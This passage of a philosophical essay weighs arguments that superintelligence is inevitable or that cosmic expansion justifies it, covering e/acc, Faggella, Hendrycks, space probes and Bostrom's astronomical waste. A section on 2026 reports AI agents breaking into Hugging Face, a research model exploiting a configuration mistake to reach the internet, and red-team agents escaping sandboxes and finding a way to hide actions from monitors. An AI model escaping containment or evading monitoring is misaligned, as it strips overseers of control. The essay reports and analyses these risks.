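The record on weapons is worse. The United States renounced biological weapons in 1969, and the Biological Weapons Convention came into force in 1975. The Soviet Union signed it and then secretly ran an enormous biological weapons programme. In 1979, anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than sixty people, and Soviet officials blamed tainted meat. The treaty provided for no routine inspections, so the other members had little chance of proving the violation.

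An early attempt to stop the development of the hydrogen bomb failed. In October 1949, two months after the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb, a committee of scientific advisers under Robert Oppenheimer recommended against developing the hydrogen bomb. President Truman ordered the work to continue in January 1950, and the first American test followed in 1952. This is much like the military momentum de Garis describes, although Truman still had to make the decision and had been advised to decide otherwise.

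Superintelligence looks more like the hydrogen bomb than like cloning, because whoever builds it expects to gain a great deal. It would be easier to monitor in that training the largest models takes huge data centres that are hard to hide, but a finished model is a file that someone could steal or copy. These cases give little confidence that a ban would last for ever, but they do show that people don't always build what they can.

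### The pauses of 2026

Recent decisions by AI companies provide some evidence on whether building such machines is inevitable. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The following month, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas*, OpenAI said it had "temporarily slowed the pace of scaling". It had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on models it intended to release, while hardening its research environments and extending its monitoring. Its largest planned training run was still on hold. At the end of August, Anthropic announced that it had paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks.

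On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published "We Must Pace the Frontier". He called for outside evaluators working inside AI companies, industry-wide coordination on the pace of progress, and cooperation between countries. The news agency ANI reported that Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed and promised to match Anthropic's commitment on evaluators. Anthropic had committed on its own only to that step, so neither company had promised to slow down. Later that month, Donald Trump said that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", according to CBS News and the Associated Press.

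By then OpenAI had stopped again. One of its research models had taken advantage of a configuration mistake and gained limited access to the internet, so the company paused the training of its strongest models. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that training resumed on 1 October, though OpenAI did not announce this until 23 October. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings* cites OpenAI's own figure of 11 days for the pause.

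During part of that time, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws in open-source software, moved between systems and reached the live internet. OpenAI fixed these flaws and said it had found no route that agents could trivially exploit while hiding from its monitors. In an earlier pilot review, the evaluators METR and Redwood Research had also found weaknesses, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had since patched every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.

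These pauses disprove the most literal version of "cannot be stopped". A company with strong rivals stopped twice in about two months, and neither human curiosity nor the market prevented it. But OpenAI paused so that it could continue more safely, decided for itself when it was ready, and lost less than two weeks in September. The pauses don't show whether a company would hold back for five years while a competitor went ahead. Holding back that long would probably require a binding agreement, and the American president had just spoken against slowing down.

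### Why builders may want to believe it

In November, *Handing over humanity* (Teslo, 2026) quoted an unnamed builder at a big AI company who called superintelligence something "which we cannot stop at this point". The builder expected a benevolent AI to rule humanity permanently, but said he did not prefer this outcome. Teslo had lived in San Francisco for only three weeks but had already found such thinking common there. Teslo adds that working closely on a technology does not make people especially good at predicting its effects on society.

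Expert agreement may also be weak evidence because experts can repeat a forecast that is already popular in their field. *Making AI Inevitable* (2025) examines Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014). Bostrom rejected Vernor Vinge and Ray Kurzweil's arguments for a coming "Singularity", a runaway growth of machine intelligence, and relied instead on surveys in which experts expected human-level machines by about the middle of the century. But Vinge and Kurzweil's ideas were widespread in the field, so the experts may have been repeating the forecast that the surveys were meant to replace. The forecast could still be right, and AI's progress since 2014 makes it more credible, but the surveys aren't an independent check on it.

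Jan Kulveit, who works on AI safety, suggests a psychological reason for the belief. In *The Memetics of AI Successionism*, he treats ideas as competing to spread, and argues that some spread because they relieve a conflict in people's minds. Most people who build advanced AI know the basic case that it could be disastrous, yet they keep building it and think of themselves as good. This conflict is painful, especially for those closest to the work. Kulveit adds other sources of discomfort, such as grief at becoming obsolete, dread of extinction, and the wish to be on the winning side of history.

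An idea will therefore do well among builders if it casts them as heroes and promises a good future. Successionism does both, and it can draw on familiar ideas, such as that humans are cruel apes, that the machines are our children, or that history has already decided. For the last, Kulveit cites an essay by Matthew Barnett, Tamay Besiroglu and Ege Erdil, who write that the only real choice is whether to hasten the technological revolution or wait for others to start it. He doesn't claim that builders usually justify their work this way. They can also tell themselves that the risk is low, or that it is better for good people to build the machines first.

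However, explaining why someone would like to believe something does not show that it is false. Kulveit says he is not examining whether the successionists' claims are true, although he thinks they are false and dangerous. Some successionists may never have felt the fear he thinks their theory relieves. He also warns that every genocidal ideology has claimed to understand the arc of history. That is a reason for suspicion, but many people who opposed slavery also thought history was on their side.

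His opponents can offer the same kind of explanation. Shanghai Municipal Government's *AI fear exaggerated* (2025) quotes Sutton as saying that organisations and people who benefit from the fear of AI stoke it. That may be true of some of them, but we learn as little from it about the danger as we learn from Kulveit's theory about whether anyone can stop superintelligence.

Kulveit's account does affect how far we should trust builders' testimony. If they would find it comforting to believe superintelligence is inevitable whether or not it were true, the number of them who believe it is poor evidence. The belief can also comfort someone who, like the man Teslo met, doesn't welcome the result. As long as he thinks nobody can stop superintelligence, he can dislike where it is heading and keep helping to build it without having to decide whether to continue.

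## Do physics and evolution make expansion a duty?

The argument from human nature fails if people lack the drive to expand, or if they are free to ignore it. Some supporters of AI therefore start from physics. They think that the universe tends towards growth, that life and civilisation are part of this tendency, and that people ought to help it along. The best-known case for this is *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* (2022), by Beff Jezos and bayeslord, the pseudonymous founders of effective accelerationism. Jezos is Guillaume Verdon, a physicist who founded the computing company Extropic.

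### The e/acc argument

Free energy is energy that can still do work, like the energy in sunlight or petrol. When a car burns petrol, the energy spreads out as waste heat, a process physicists call dissipation. This raises total entropy, which is roughly a measure of how widely energy has spread. Jezos and bayeslord claim that matter with a supply of free energy tends to rearrange itself so that it captures and dissipates more of that energy. They say that life began this way, that organisms replicate because more copies use up free energy faster, and that intelligence came later as a way to find resources. Since companies and states also compete for resources, Jezos and bayeslord regard capitalism as a form of intelligence that directs energy towards the growth of civilisation.

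They infer that the universe favours larger and smarter civilisations, and they want to follow its "will" by speeding the process up. (Tsiolkovsky had also written of the universe's will.) They don't care whether these civilisations are human, since e/acc has "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate". Most free energy lies beyond the solar system, and Jezos, who considers himself a post-humanist, thinks consciousness will have to leave biological bodies to spread to the stars.

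The same reasoning makes them hostile to regulation. They cite the biologist R. A. Fisher's theorem that a population's average fitness rises at a rate proportional to the variation in fitness among its members. They argue that civilisation will adapt more slowly if regulators suppress variety. That may be true of markets, but fitness in Fisher's sense is just success at multiplying, which can harm others, as when variety helps bacteria adapt to an antibiotic.

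### What Jeremy England found

The physics behind e/acc comes mostly from Jeremy England. In "Statistical physics of self-replication" (2013), England, then at MIT, asked how much heat something must give off when it copies itself. He started from a theorem by Gavin Crooks, which says that a process is more likely than the same process running backwards by a factor of e^σ, where σ is the entropy the process produces, in suitable units. A breaking egg produces a great deal of entropy, so nobody ever sees a broken egg reassemble itself.

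England applied this to a replicator that makes copies at a rate g, when the copying reverses itself at a rate δ. He found that

heat released + change in internal entropy ≥ ln(g/δ)

for each copy, again in suitable units. If copying happens a thousand times as fast as its reversal, the left side must be at least 6.9. If it happens a million times as fast, the left side must be at least 13.8. So anything that copies itself quickly and durably has to pay a minimum cost in entropy, usually as heat. England did not show that giving off more heat makes a replicator copy itself faster. A cell can waste energy without dividing, just as a car needs a certain amount of petrol for a journey but can also leak it.

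In a 2015 article, England described dissipative adaptation, a process that can occur in matter driven by an outside source of energy, such as particles in an oscillating field. Some arrangements of the particles absorb energy from the source better than others, and the absorbed energy can carry the particles over a barrier into a new arrangement. If they then dissipate that energy, they are unlikely to go back. Over time, the particles may end up in arrangements that look well suited to the energy source. *The predictive power of dissipative adaptation*, an essay about e/acc, places this idea at the core of the movement.

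Jezos and bayeslord take it to mean that the universe "exponentially favors" futures in which matter dissipates more. But Crooks's theorem compares a process with its own reverse. To compare two different futures, we would also need to know how easily matter can reach each of them. A can of petrol would produce far more entropy by burning than by sitting in a garage, yet it can sit there for years because nothing lights it. England's theory allows for such barriers. In 2021, he and his colleagues also reported experiments in which a group of small flapping robots tended to settle into the arrangements where their own flapping jostled them least. This tendency differs from dissipating as much as possible.

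England's work also does not show that life had to appear, that evolution must produce intelligence, or that a civilisation can be measured by its waste heat. Even a sympathetic essay, *Effective accelerationism (e/acc) is good*, suggests that physicists may need very different theories to explain how life and consciousness emerge.

### Stars, bonfires and tar

Even if England's work supported everything that e/acc takes from it, people could not use thermodynamics to decide what to do. The second law states that total entropy never falls, and every possible action obeys it. Building a data centre raises total entropy, and so does turning the site into a park. Mill made the same objection to telling people to follow nature, since nobody can disobey nature's laws.

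An e/acc supporter could reply that we should prefer actions that raise entropy faster. But then civilisation would be a strange thing to care about, because the Sun gives off about 4 × 10²⁶ watts, roughly twenty trillion times the power that all of humanity uses.

A better measure might be power per kilogram, which the astrophysicist Eric Chaisson has used to compare galaxies, stars, animals and societies. The Sun gives off about 0.0002 watts per kilogram and a resting person more than one, but dry wood that burns up in an hour gives off about 4,000, so a bonfire ranks far above a person. Dissipating sunlight doesn't require anything complex either. A solar panel might power a school, but tar absorbs sunlight just as well and turns it straight into heat, so someone who only wanted dissipation could cover the Sahara with tar instead.

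A commenter on *Alignment and succession* advises extreme scepticism towards any formula that assigns the most value to a uniform gas cloud. A committed supporter might still defend such a formula. A commenter on *What's the deal with Effective Accelerationism (e/acc)?* imagines one replying that entropy is the universe's true goal, and that humans rebelled against it when they came to want love, friendship and survival. This position is consistent, but it gives people who want love and friendship no reason to adopt it.

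Jezos and bayeslord do not want a universe of tar either. They first write of civilisations converting free energy into entropy, but when they describe the will of the universe, they write of converting it into "utility". This is a large change, because a physicist can measure entropy without knowing what anybody wants, but something has utility only if it is useful or good for someone. The school is better than the tar because children learn in it, and that reason does not come from thermodynamics.

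A reader's comment below the *Notes* makes the objection with the example of a doctor who could treat a woman's cancer but declines because, he says, the universe wills that she die and return her nitrogen, carbon and phosphorus to younger living things. He may be right about the chemistry, but that gives her no reason to go without the treatment she still wants.

### What grows is what lasts

A more promising reply appeals to survival rather than treating dissipation as good. Jezos and bayeslord argue that higher forms of intelligence will be "naturally statistically favored" because they are better at finding resources, and that keeping civilisation in its current state is likely to end in catastrophe. If things that stop growing disappear, anyone who wants human knowledge or consciousness to survive has a reason to help it grow. Unlike the argument from physics, this one has a moral premise,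 and most people would accept it because they want what they love to last.

However, growing and lasting are different. Yeast in grape juice multiplies rapidly until its own alcohol kills it. A thing can also last by turning into something else. If humanity survived only by becoming machines that cared about nothing we value, people who wanted to preserve human knowledge or love might not think they had succeeded. And if the universe does favour growth so strongly, it is unclear why people need to campaign for it.

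People who look for a direction in cosmic history also disagree about what it is. Stewart (2019), in *The Trajectory of Evolution and Its Implications for Humanity*, argues that selection has driven life along a trajectory that humanity can use as a guide. Smart (2021), in *The Goodness of the Universe*, describes his "transcension hypothesis" that advanced intelligence everywhere may be bound to move into ever smaller and denser domains, with richer simulations and feelings, instead of spreading through outer space. If Smart is right, a civilisation that follows the universe's direction should stay close to home. A supporter of expansion who learned this would presumably still want to expand, which suggests that she has other reasons for wanting it.

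### Faggella's worthy successor

Daniel Faggella, who researches the AI market and hosts the podcast The Trajectory, is more selective about what should grow. His essay "A Worthy Successor" describes a posthuman intelligence so capable and morally valuable that we would gladly let it, rather than humanity, decide the future of life. His interview series on this theme explores which posthuman intelligences "deserve to steer the future", according to the page for one interview, The Trajectory's *AGI That Evolves Our Values Without Replacing Them*.

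Faggella's main term is "potentia", by which he means the whole range of powers that help living things survive, including shells, wings, memory and science. He takes the term from Spinoza, who held that each thing strives to continue existing. Faggella thinks potentia has grown enormously since the first cells and could grow far beyond humans. He cares more about life as a whole than about any one species, and compares life to a flame and each species to a torch that carries it for a while.

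For Faggella, a worthy successor must be conscious and "autopoietic", meaning that it keeps creating new powers for itself and so keeps expanding potentia. An unconscious machine that conquered the galaxy would not qualify, and neither would a blissfully happy machine that never tried anything new. Because most possible machines might fail these conditions, he does not share the e/acc faith in letting the process run. He opposes an arms race between AI companies and wants governments to coordinate before anyone builds a successor.

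His conditions improve on dissipation, but potentia is a poor measure of moral value. Faggella has suggested that a successor would be more valuable than all of humanity because it would be more capable, more intelligent and better at surviving. But doctors don't think a patient matters less because she is less likely to survive. His requirement of consciousness is easier to defend, since it is hard to see how anything could go well or badly for a being that feels nothing. But if consciousness is the source of value, new powers matter only if they make conscious lives better, and Faggella would need a separate argument that these powers must keep expanding.

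The builders would also have to know whether their machine was conscious. Faggella interviewed the philosopher Susan Schneider about this in The Trajectory's *Intelligence Is Everywhere, Consciousness Maybe Not*. As the title suggests, a machine might be intelligent without being conscious. Scientists have no agreed test for consciousness, and a machine that had learned from human writing could eloquently describe having feelings whether or not it had any.

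Faggella's view is unusual, but he has found an audience close to the companies that might build a successor. in.gr's *Όταν οι μηχανές θα κληρονομήσουν τη Γη* (2026) reports on a symposium he held at the New York Academy of Sciences, with guests connected to Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI. Brad Carson, a former US congressman, objected that he wanted AI to be a tool that helps humans flourish. Faggella told dissenters that they were probably in the only room in the country where most people disagreed with them.

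### What spreads best

Even a worthy successor's descendants or copies might compete with each other. In "Burning the Cosmic Commons" (1998), the economist Robin Hanson asked what such competition would do to interstellar colonists. In his model, colonists travel between "oases", such as star systems with useful resources. At each one, they decide how long to stay, how many "seeds" to launch towards other oases, and how far and fast to send them.

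If nobody owns the oases ahead, a colony that lingers to enjoy its own oasis, or saves some resources for later, will lose the next ones to colonies that launched sooner. After many steps, the frontier will consist of the descendants of colonists who put nearly everything into going further. The first colonists may have left home for science or adventure, but their motives will no longer affect how the frontier behaves. Hanson's prediction doesn't cover those behind the frontier, who might live quite differently on whatever the first wave leaves them. It also holds only if nobody can claim distant oases in advance and defend them.

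In "The Future of Human Evolution" (2004), the philosopher Nick Bostrom suggested that humour, music, dancing and much else that makes life worthwhile may have evolved partly to show off a person's qualities. If future beings can check each other's qualities more easily, those who still spend time dancing will be at a competitive disadvantage. Competition could also eliminate consciousness. Minds might become assemblies of specialised modules that they copy and trade, and the most productive assemblies might not be conscious. The result could be a very complex and intelligent civilisation that contained nobody whose life was worth living.

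Small differences could cause this if competition lasted long enough. Suppose two lineages start with one unit of resources each, and whatever a lineage invests in growth doubles every generation. One invests everything, while the other spends a tenth of its resources on music, friendship and looking after its elderly, so its resources multiply by 1.8 each generation instead of 2.

| Generation | Lineage that only grows | Lineage that spends a tenth on other things | Second lineage's share of the total |
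|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 50% |
| 10 | 1,024 | 357 | 26% |
| 50 | 1.1 × 10¹⁵ | 5.8 × 10¹² | 0.5% |
| 100 | 1.3 × 10³⁰ | 3.4 × 10²⁵ | 0.003% |

A head start doesn't help for long. Even if the musical lineage began with 99% of all resources, the other lineage would overtake it in the forty-fourth generation.

The musical lineage still becomes immensely rich, and if resources were unlimited, it might not care that its rival was richer. But it is in danger once the two compete for the same finite space. The calculation also assumes that the tenth spent on music and friendship contributes nothing to growth. If it made the other nine-tenths about 11% more productive, the lineages would grow equally fast, and if it helped more than that, the musical one would grow faster. This is quite possible for humans, who often work badly when they are tired and lonely, but it may not be true of machines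 that can be copied and never get tired or lonely.

Bostrom's remedy was to change what competition rewards. For example, a 10% tax on the first lineage's investment would remove its advantage. But someone would have to be able to collect the tax everywhere, and he concluded that under some conditions only a "singleton" could do this, meaning a single authority at the highest level that can prevent any challenge to its rule. A singleton could also be a tyranny, so the remedy is risky.

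Jezos and bayeslord dismiss the worry that the machines might feel nothing, writing that such "zombie" intelligences would be at a thermodynamic and evolutionary disadvantage. They support this only with the conjecture that thinking becomes conscious when it is complex enough. They might be right, but Bostrom's modular minds show how the conjecture could be false. A commenter on *Based Beff Jezos and the Accelerationists* reports that Jezos thinks a world with less consciousness would have less value. If that report is accurate, he cares about something besides growth, and should want to be able to slow down in case unconscious machines grow faster.

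### Selection among AI systems

Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, argues that similar competition could begin on Earth, well before anyone reaches another star. He relies on the biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection: individuals must vary, later ones must resemble earlier ones, and some variants must spread faster than others. None of these requires DNA. AI systems differ in their goals and abilities, developers base new systems on old ones, and customers copy or buy some systems more than others.

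In Hendrycks's main example, one company orders its AI never to break the law, while a less responsible competitor tells its own AI not to get caught. The second AI has all the first one's options, plus illegal ones. It may rarely use those, but it will sometimes make money where the first cannot, so other companies will be tempted to copy it. Hendrycks calls the AIs that spread this way selfish, but he doesn't mean that they intend harm. A cuckoo, similarly, lays its eggs in another bird's nest without intending to hurt that bird. He adds that software can go through many generations in minutes, which would leave people little time to notice a bad trend.

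However, selection need not work against the people doing it. Breeders turned wolves into sheepdogs and lapdogs. Hendrycks himself uses web browsers as an example of evolution outside biology, and competition between them seems to have worked well for users, who abandoned Internet Explorer when it was slow and insecure. But people can select only for what they can observe. A breeder soon finds out whether a dog bites, whereas a company may not find out that its AI only appears useful or discreetly breaks the law. Hendrycks expects such systems to spread too.

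He concludes that we should counteract selection by designing AIs' motivations carefully, constraining their actions and building institutions that encourage cooperation. He and the e/acc founders all expect competition to favour whatever is best at acquiring resources, but they disagree about whether people should welcome what it favours. Neither Fisher's theorem nor Lewontin's conditions can settle that disagreement.

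### Does intelligence help a species last?

Klotz (2026) argues in the paper *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?* that nobody has established that intelligence helps a species survive in the long run. *Homo sapiens* is about 300,000 years old, while horseshoe crabs have lasted for more than 450 million years, about 1,500 times as long, and cyanobacteria for billions. If intelligence does not help species survive in the long run, the claim that what grows is what lasts is also in doubt.

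The comparison is somewhat unfair because horseshoe crabs are a group of species, more comparable to primates or mammals than to a single species. Klotz also acknowledges survivorship bias, since we notice the simple lineages that lasted and forget the many that died out. Neither objection undermines his more limited claim that our own record is too short to prove much.

His evidence from mass extinctions is more direct. When an asteroid hit the Earth 66 million years ago, the animals that survived tended to be small, to eat many kinds of food, and to burrow or live in water. Palaeontologists don't list intelligence among the traits that helped, and mammals' brains grew larger only afterwards. Klotz also cites two studies of living animals, which together show that a larger brain can help an individual but endanger its species. Birds with relatively large brains are less likely to die in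 a given period, but mammal species with larger brains are at greater risk of extinction because they have longer pregnancies and smaller litters.

Klotz then argues that general intelligence is the only survival strategy that threatens the species that uses it. Humans have created nuclear weapons and may create engineered plagues, while horseshoe crabs have never endangered their own species. He may be overstating how unusual humans are. Some geologists think that cyanobacteria brought on a severe ice age when they filled the air with oxygen, which probably harmed the cyanobacteria too. But humans have found more ways to destroy themselves, and found them faster. Klotz thinks artificial general intelligence would have the same problem even if it shared human values, because anything able to transform its surroundings can also have effects it didn't predict.

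The objection Klotz finds most compelling is that only an intelligent species could deflect an asteroid. He replies that no intelligent species has yet prevented its own extinction, and that humans seem to invent new dangers faster than they learn to control them. This worry is reasonable, though the record of one species can't show whether that will always be true. Klotz says the evolutionary argument is suggestive, not conclusive. He asks that people who want to build general intelligence be required to show that the risks are manageable, but he does not ask for AI research to end.

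One of his findings does support expansion. A wide geographic range was the most consistent advantage in past mass extinctions, presumably because a disaster in one region left survivors in another. A supporter of space settlement could fairly cite this as a reason to put people on more than one planet. But unlike an asteroid, a superintelligence that got out of control could follow them there.

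## Does expansion need machines that could supersede us?

Spreading out has helped animals survive mass extinctions, so people may have a good reason to settle other worlds, whether or not they have an innate drive to do so. But de Garis wants to build artilects, machines that could supersede humanity, and not just spaceships. If humans can expand without such machines, the benefits of expansion give them no reason to risk building them.

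### The case for machine explorers

Martin Rees, then Britain's Astronomer Royal, thinks machines or beings very unlike us will make the longest space journeys. In Nautilus' *Why Alien Life Will Be Robotic* (2015), he calls space a hostile place for biological intelligence. He admits that the Curiosity rover on Mars may miss discoveries that no human geologist could overlook. But because robots are improving fast and astronauts remain far more expensive, he sees little practical purpose in sending people into space, though he says he is all for it as a human being. In *The end of astronauts*, Rees and Goldsmith add that nobody dies when a robot is lost.

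Distance makes the problem much worse. Jukic (2023), in *The Only Reason to Explore Space*, estimates that the fastest spacecraft so far would take 18,000 years, or about 720 human generations, to reach Alpha Centauri, the nearest star system. The ship would have to recycle its air, water and food the whole way. Rees told The Independent, in *Robots created by aliens will conquer space ahead of humans*, that travel beyond the solar system will be "a post-human enterprise", because the journeys are too long for mortal minds and bodies.

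The historian of astronomy Steven Dick reaches a similar conclusion from the probable age of other civilisations. *Bringing Culture to Cosmos* (Dick 2003) argues that the oldest could be billions of years old, and that culture changes far faster than bodies do. His proposed "Intelligence Principle" holds that the drive to maintain and improve knowledge and intelligence is the main force in cultural evolution, so any society able to raise its intelligence will do so, or endanger itself by holding back. He expects a civilisation to become "postbiological", with AI as its dominant form of intelligence, within about a thousand years of inventing computers. So if civilisations last a billion years, only one in a million would still be biological. The machines would tolerate vacuum, radiation and hard acceleration, and each generation could pass on everything it knew to the next.

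The one-in-a-million figure comes from dividing one guess by another. Dick concedes that nobody has a widely accepted theory of cultural evolution and that he is extrapolating from current trends on one planet. His principle also supports the Cosmists' case less than it seems to. In his account, societies build AI because knowledge brings advantage, and space travel then spreads the AI. This might explain why old civilisations would have both, but it doesn't show that a society needs AI to travel through space.

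Rees leaves more room for people than his headlines suggest. He exempts uncrewed probes and DNA samples from his claim about interstellar travel, and his post-humans could be organic creatures who have overcome death or learned to hibernate. A person who could hibernate for 18,000 years and wake in good health could travel to Alpha Centauri without a machine taking their place.

People also often say that AI would carry Earth's legacy beyond Earth. Rees, quoted by BBVA OpenMind, suggests that our species may have cosmic significance for "jump-starting the transition to silicon-based (and potentially immortal) entities". The idea is attractive, especially if Earth is the only planet with intelligent life. But if the legacy is just a record, it could be very small. Stuart Armstrong and Anders Sandberg, two researchers at Oxford, calculate that a gram of diamond, with two kinds of carbon atom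 serving as ones and zeros, could in principle hold all the world's data as of about 2011, with room left for a copy of every brain in Britain. A probe without goals of its own could carry that archive. A legacy that keeps growing would need minds at the destination, but those minds could leave Earth without displacing anyone who stayed.

### What a probe would have to do

The calculation about diamond comes from *Eternity in six hours*, in which Armstrong and Sandberg (2013) wanted to show how easily a civilisation could spread between galaxies, and so how odd it is that we see no aliens. Their scenario relies on self-replicating machines called von Neumann probes, after the mathematician John von Neumann. Each probe lands, mines what it finds and builds more probes.

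Their project starts with one square kilometre of solar panels on Mercury. Machines mine the planet and turn half of it into mirrors and other collectors, which orbit the Sun and beam back power for more mining. Each batch takes five years, but the power supply grows so quickly that Mercury is gone after 31 years. Electromagnetic launchers then fire the probes directly at distant galaxies. A probe needs its own rocket only to slow down on arrival. Its payload, the replicator, then settles on an asteroid or planet and starts the process again.

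Armstrong and Sandberg's preferred replicator weighs 30 grams, including its AI. Their upper limit is 500 tonnes, from a design Robert Freitas published in 1980. The last two columns of the table show how long the launchers would need all the collectors' power.

| Rocket for slowing down | Speed, as a share of light speed | Galaxies within reach | Power needed with 30-gram replicators | Power needed with 500-tonne replicators |
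|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear fission | 50% | 116 million | 30 minutes | 938 years |
| Nuclear fusion | 80% | 762 million | 6 hours | 11,400 years |
| Antimatter | 99% | 4.1 billion | 2.3 hours | 4,390 years |

These are claims about what physics allows, and nobody knows how to build most of the equipment. Armstrong and Sandberg say their weakest assumptions are about rocket efficiency and the amount of dust between galaxies. If there were ten times as many large dust particles, it would be hard to get beyond our local group of galaxies.

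The argument from striving depends on how intelligent the machines must be and how much authority they need. Freitas's design required only "basic AI", though it took 500 years to copy itself. Basic AI may not be enough, since a machine alone on an unfamiliar asteroid will meet faults that no designer foresaw. Armstrong and Sandberg don't specify how intelligent their smaller replicator would be, but they compare it to an acorn, which weighs about a gram and grows, without any thought, into a large solar-powered tree that makes more acorns. The replicator has to navigate, mine, refine, repair and copy. A government could contract out these jobs, and none of them involves deciding what happens to the people back home.

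A probe at Alpha Centauri would have to manage its own affairs, because it would wait more than eight years for an answer to any question it sent to Earth. But it could do that without having any power to govern humanity.

Armstrong and Sandberg's "police probe" is the nearest thing in their paper to a machine that rules its makers. They suggest that a dominant group might send probes everywhere first to stop rebels or rivals from settling there. Such probes could restrict the group's own descendants for a very long time. But expansion doesn't require these probes, since their purpose is to prevent others from expanding.

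Armstrong and Sandberg think their plan largely avoids the race between colonies that Hanson described, because it needs few generations. At one extreme, only two steps separate the original civilisation from its most distant colony, which leaves little time for goals to drift and makes central control easier.

### People in the solar system

Humans could do part of the work of expansion in person. Armstrong and Sandberg point out that a ship carrying several couples, life support, a large database and a factory would count as a von Neumann probe, since it could make more ships and crew. It would weigh thousands of tonnes, accelerate slowly and have a "whole host of social problems". They reject the idea as impractical, though not impossible.

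Distance is much less of an obstacle within the solar system. Jukic thinks that roughly existing technology could take people to the outer solar system and back within a lifetime, and to Mars and back in a couple of years. He sees superintelligence as a rival to this project, which would drive humans to extinction or, with luck, keep them as "tiny pets". According to Nautilus' *Humans living on Mars may not be human for long*, even Rees predicts a small colony on Mars by 2100, mostly of adventurers who pay their own way and accept that they may die. As the title implies, the colonists may not stay human, but they would be changing themselves.

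Centauri Dreams' *Building an Interstellar Philosophy* (2025) questions whether we have to choose between sending humans and sending machines. Probes can already reach the Kuiper Belt, the region of icy bodies beyond Neptune, while crews cannot. Robots could go first, and people could follow once the engines and life support were good enough. Powerful AI might help with both, for example by designing a closed greenhouse that keeps working for more than three years. The colonists could still decide where to go and what to do there.

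So the third premise is false for the solar system, unless the drive is for something only a greater mind could achieve. It is more plausible for other galaxies, but the plan still calls for machines that work for people, while the Cosmist's argument requires machines that might replace them.

### Can people stay in charge?

A Cosmist can answer that this distinction won't last, because any AI able to dismantle Mercury will be able to do as it likes. Dick quotes Roger MacGowan and Frederick Ordway, who wrote in 1966 that a society developing highly intelligent automata must resign itself to being completely dominated by them. They thought a society could avoid this only by keeping the automata well below their makers in intellect and destroying them or clearing their memories at regular intervals. The physicist Frank Tipler instead expected probes about as intelligent as humans that remained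 under the control of a flesh-and-blood species.

People who discuss AI for a living still disagree about this. Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, used language models to extract the reasoning about AI risk from several hundred interviews on the Lex Fridman podcast. The pessimists' main argument about existential risk was loss of control. Koçak and colleagues traced disagreements between optimists and pessimists to their roots and found that 40% concerned what causes what, 26% concerned forecasts and only 11% concerned values. Podcast guests are not a representative sample, and the method captures only the reasons people give in public. But the result fits this part of the debate, in which almost everyone would like obedient machines that build starships but people disagree about whether anyone can make them.

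The AI researcher Yann LeCun expects AI capabilities to grow gradually, with countermeasures developing alongside them, as they have for earlier technologies. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy compares permanent control of superintelligence to a perpetual motion machine. He argues that it would require writing the most complex software ever and keeping it free of bugs for a hundred years or more, with no second chance after a disaster.

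Yampolskiy's demand is severe, and replicating probes make it harder to meet, because a probe bound for another galaxy would have to keep its purpose for hundreds of millions of years and then copy it correctly. But a faulty probe in another galaxy is mainly a danger to that galaxy. I worry more about the machinery near the Sun. A system that ran the collectors would control trillions of times as much power as humanity now uses, so it would be very well placed to rule even if nobody had asked it to. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in 2026 were far less powerful, and their makers still did not keep them in bounds.

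This is a serious objection to letting one AI system run an industry on that scale, but it doesn't establish the Cosmist's premise. If nobody can control such a system, the risk of supersession is a drawback of expanding between galaxies. People could respond by settling the solar system with weaker machines, or by waiting until they know how to control stronger ones. The Cosmist therefore has to explain why they shouldn't wait.

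### What a delay costs

The best-known case for hurrying comes from *Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom, 2003), which ends up arguing for the opposite. It starts from the fact that stars are shining on empty space when their energy could be supporting people. Bostrom assumes that the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies around our own, has 10¹³ stars, that an advanced civilisation could get 10⁴² computer operations a second from each, and that simulating a human mind takes 10¹⁷ operations a second. That leaves room for 10³⁸ simulated people at a time, so each century of delay loses about 10³⁸ lives. If simulations don't count and each star instead supports ten billion biological humans, each second of delay still loses more than ten trillion potential lives.

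On these numbers, it looks as if nothing could matter more than speed. But the same numbers make failure far worse than delay. (EA Forum's *Astronomical waste* notes that writers often use Bostrom's phrase for the cost of failed expansion, when his title refers to the cost of late expansion.) Galaxies last for billions of years, so a civilisation that starts a year late loses only about a billionth of what it could have had. Call the value of the whole attainable future V. Then:

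- one year of delay costs V × 0.000000001
- one percentage point less risk of losing the future gains V × 0.01
- 0.01 ÷ 0.000000001 = 10,000,000 years

A one-percentage-point reduction in existential risk is therefore worth a delay of "over 10 million years", according to Bostrom. The exact figure depends on the initial chance of success, because delay makes no difference in the cases where the future is lost anyway. If waiting raises the chance of success from 99% to 100%, the break-even delay is ten million years. If it raises the chance from 50% to 51%, the break-even delay is almost twenty million. By the same arithmetic, a ten-year pause in building superintelligence would be worthwhile if it reduced the risk by more than about one in a hundred million.

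The calculation leaves out whatever else might go wrong in the meantime, so it should not be read as advice to wait ten million years. If nuclear war, asteroids and plagues together had a one in ten thousand chance each year of ending civilisation for good, the risk from a century of waiting would offset the whole percentage point. Someone who thinks AI would protect us from those dangers can fairly argue for building it sooner, but that argument is about safety and depends on an estimate of how dangerous the AI is.

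Bostrom also assumes that future lives would be worth living and that a life's value doesn't depend on how many others there are or when it is lived. He says these conditions can be relaxed somewhat. He also considers people who reject the calculation altogether because they think we have no duty to bring happy people into existence. If our obligations are mainly to people who exist or will exist anyway, extinction is bad because it cuts their lives short. But old age does that too, and faster technology might save some of them from it, perhaps for long enough to benefit from space colonization. On this view, people have to balance speed against safety.

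That is a better argument for haste than the one about wasted starlight, because the people who would benefit are already alive and many of them are ill. But it doesn't support the case of a Cosmist who would accept extinction, because these people benefit only if they survive the machine meant to cure them.

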